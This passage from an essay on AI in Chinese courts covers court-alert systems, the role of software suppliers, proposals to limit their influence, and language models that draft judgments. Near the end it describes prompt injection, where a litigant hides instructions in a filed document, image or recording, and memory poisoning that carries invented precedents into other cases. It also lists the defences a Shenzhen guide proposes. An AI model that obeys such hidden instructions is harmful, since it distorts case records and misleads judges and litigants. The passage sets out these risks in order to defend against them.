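Many of these alerts are hard to object to. One might warn that a civil court is about to award compensation that a criminal court has already ordered, and a judge loses no worthwhile freedom by having to answer it. Shanghai has also built models to make rulings more uniform in areas such as dangerous driving, where judges may have good reasons to differ. Having to respond to an alert puts more pressure on judges in such cases, particularly if a superior can see the response.

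### The companies behind the software

Zheng argues that technology companies now take part in judging without holding any judicial office. Courts need help with their caseloads, and companies want the business. iFlytek, which helped build the 206 system, earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from its products for courts, police and related agencies. Another supplier, Thunisoft, has equipped more than 5,000 courtrooms and handles over 20,000 hours of hearing recordings a day.

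Some companies also influence procedure. In Hefei, a court and iFlytek set up a joint centre whose staff deliver documents, schedule hearings and take transcripts. More controversially, Zheng claims that suppliers affect the judgment itself. Their engineers help decide which cases a program treats as similar and what it recommends. Judges may reject the result, but are uncomfortable doing so because it looks scientific. Zheng also points to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer they see.

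Zheng offers little direct evidence that Chinese judges behave this way, and the foreign examples, from Colombia and India, concern judges who chose to consult ChatGPT. Wu and Lin's finding that Shanghai prosecutors struggled to depart from a suggested sentence is better support, although prosecutors are not judges. But many judges told Zheng that their courts' systems were unintelligent and unpleasant to use. Some refused to use them, which left the companies that built the systems little influence over those judges' decisions.

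The proposed remedy is "limited participation". Companies would build and maintain the tools but would not help make legal rules or decide the most important questions, such as a defendant's guilt. Zheng also includes whether a government agency acted legally, the central question in Jiang's field of administrative law. Judges with a technical problem would go through their court's technology office instead of dealing directly with the supplier's staff. Courts would avoid exclusive contracts and remove suppliers whose products failed. Companies would have no access to the most sensitive state data and would delete or seal other data on a court's instructions once the work was done.

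Keeping judges and engineers apart would make corruption and private lobbying harder. It would do less to address the influence engineers have already built into the software through their choice of data and labels. Zheng's proposal for limited disclosure addresses that problem more directly. Where an algorithm seriously affects a fair trial or a person's basic rights, the company would disclose how it works to the court and the affected person under a confidentiality agreement. This would give defendants part of the right to challenge AI that the SPC left out in 2022, but they would first have to know that the judge had used AI.

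### Language models that draft judgments

Language models have made it harder to draw the line between helping a judge and deciding a case. A tool that finds similar cases gives a judge material to read, while a language model can write the whole judgment, including the reasons. Zheng reports that a district court in Zhuhai, in southern China, launched a platform in September 2024 that answers legal questions, prepares outlines and writes judgments. An AI assistant at Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate People's Court summarises the parties' arguments and compares their accounts of the facts.

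In 2024, Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court introduced its own AI trial system, based on the SPC's model. The Oxford Institute reports that courts in Hainan province say their AI drafting software cuts the time needed to write a judgment by 70%. Judges could be saving time on typing and formatting, or they could be thinking less about the case. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often judges change the draft's reasoning or result, and no such figures have been found.

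The most detailed limits so far come from Shenzhen. In May 2026 its Intermediate People's Court and three research bodies, including Tsinghua University's institute for internet justice, published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the Use of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field"). It is local guidance, not an SPC rule. The court and its partners warn that judges could "hollow out" their own powers by giving an agent only the final instruction, such as to generate a judgment, and skipping the fact-finding and legal reasoning.

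They propose building the auxiliary principle into the software. The system should block requests for "judgment suggestions" or one-click conclusions, and a person must confirm every key decision before the agent continues. This is stricter than the 2022 Opinions, in which the SPC encouraged "adjudication assistance" in all types of case. Taken literally, the ban would also cover the sentencing suggestions in Shanghai's 206 system.

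The guide also covers a danger that the SPC did not mention in 2022. A litigant could hide instructions to the AI in a document, image or recording filed with the court, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that followed them might change its summary of the case without the judge noticing. False statutes or invented precedents in a filing could also cause errors, and an agent with long-term memory could carry these into other cases. The court and its partners want software to extract the relevant information from filings before an agent processes it. They also want agents to rely only on approved legal databases, keep each case separate and log every action.

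These precautions can stop an agent from acting without approval, but they cannot make a judge read carefully before approving. Jia reports that judges in China's lowest-level courts closed an average of 274 cases each in 2022. With about 250 working days a year, that is less than one day per case for reading the file, holding the hearing and writing the judgment. A judge with so little time has a strong reason to accept a draft that looks finished and is less likely to find a mistake in it.
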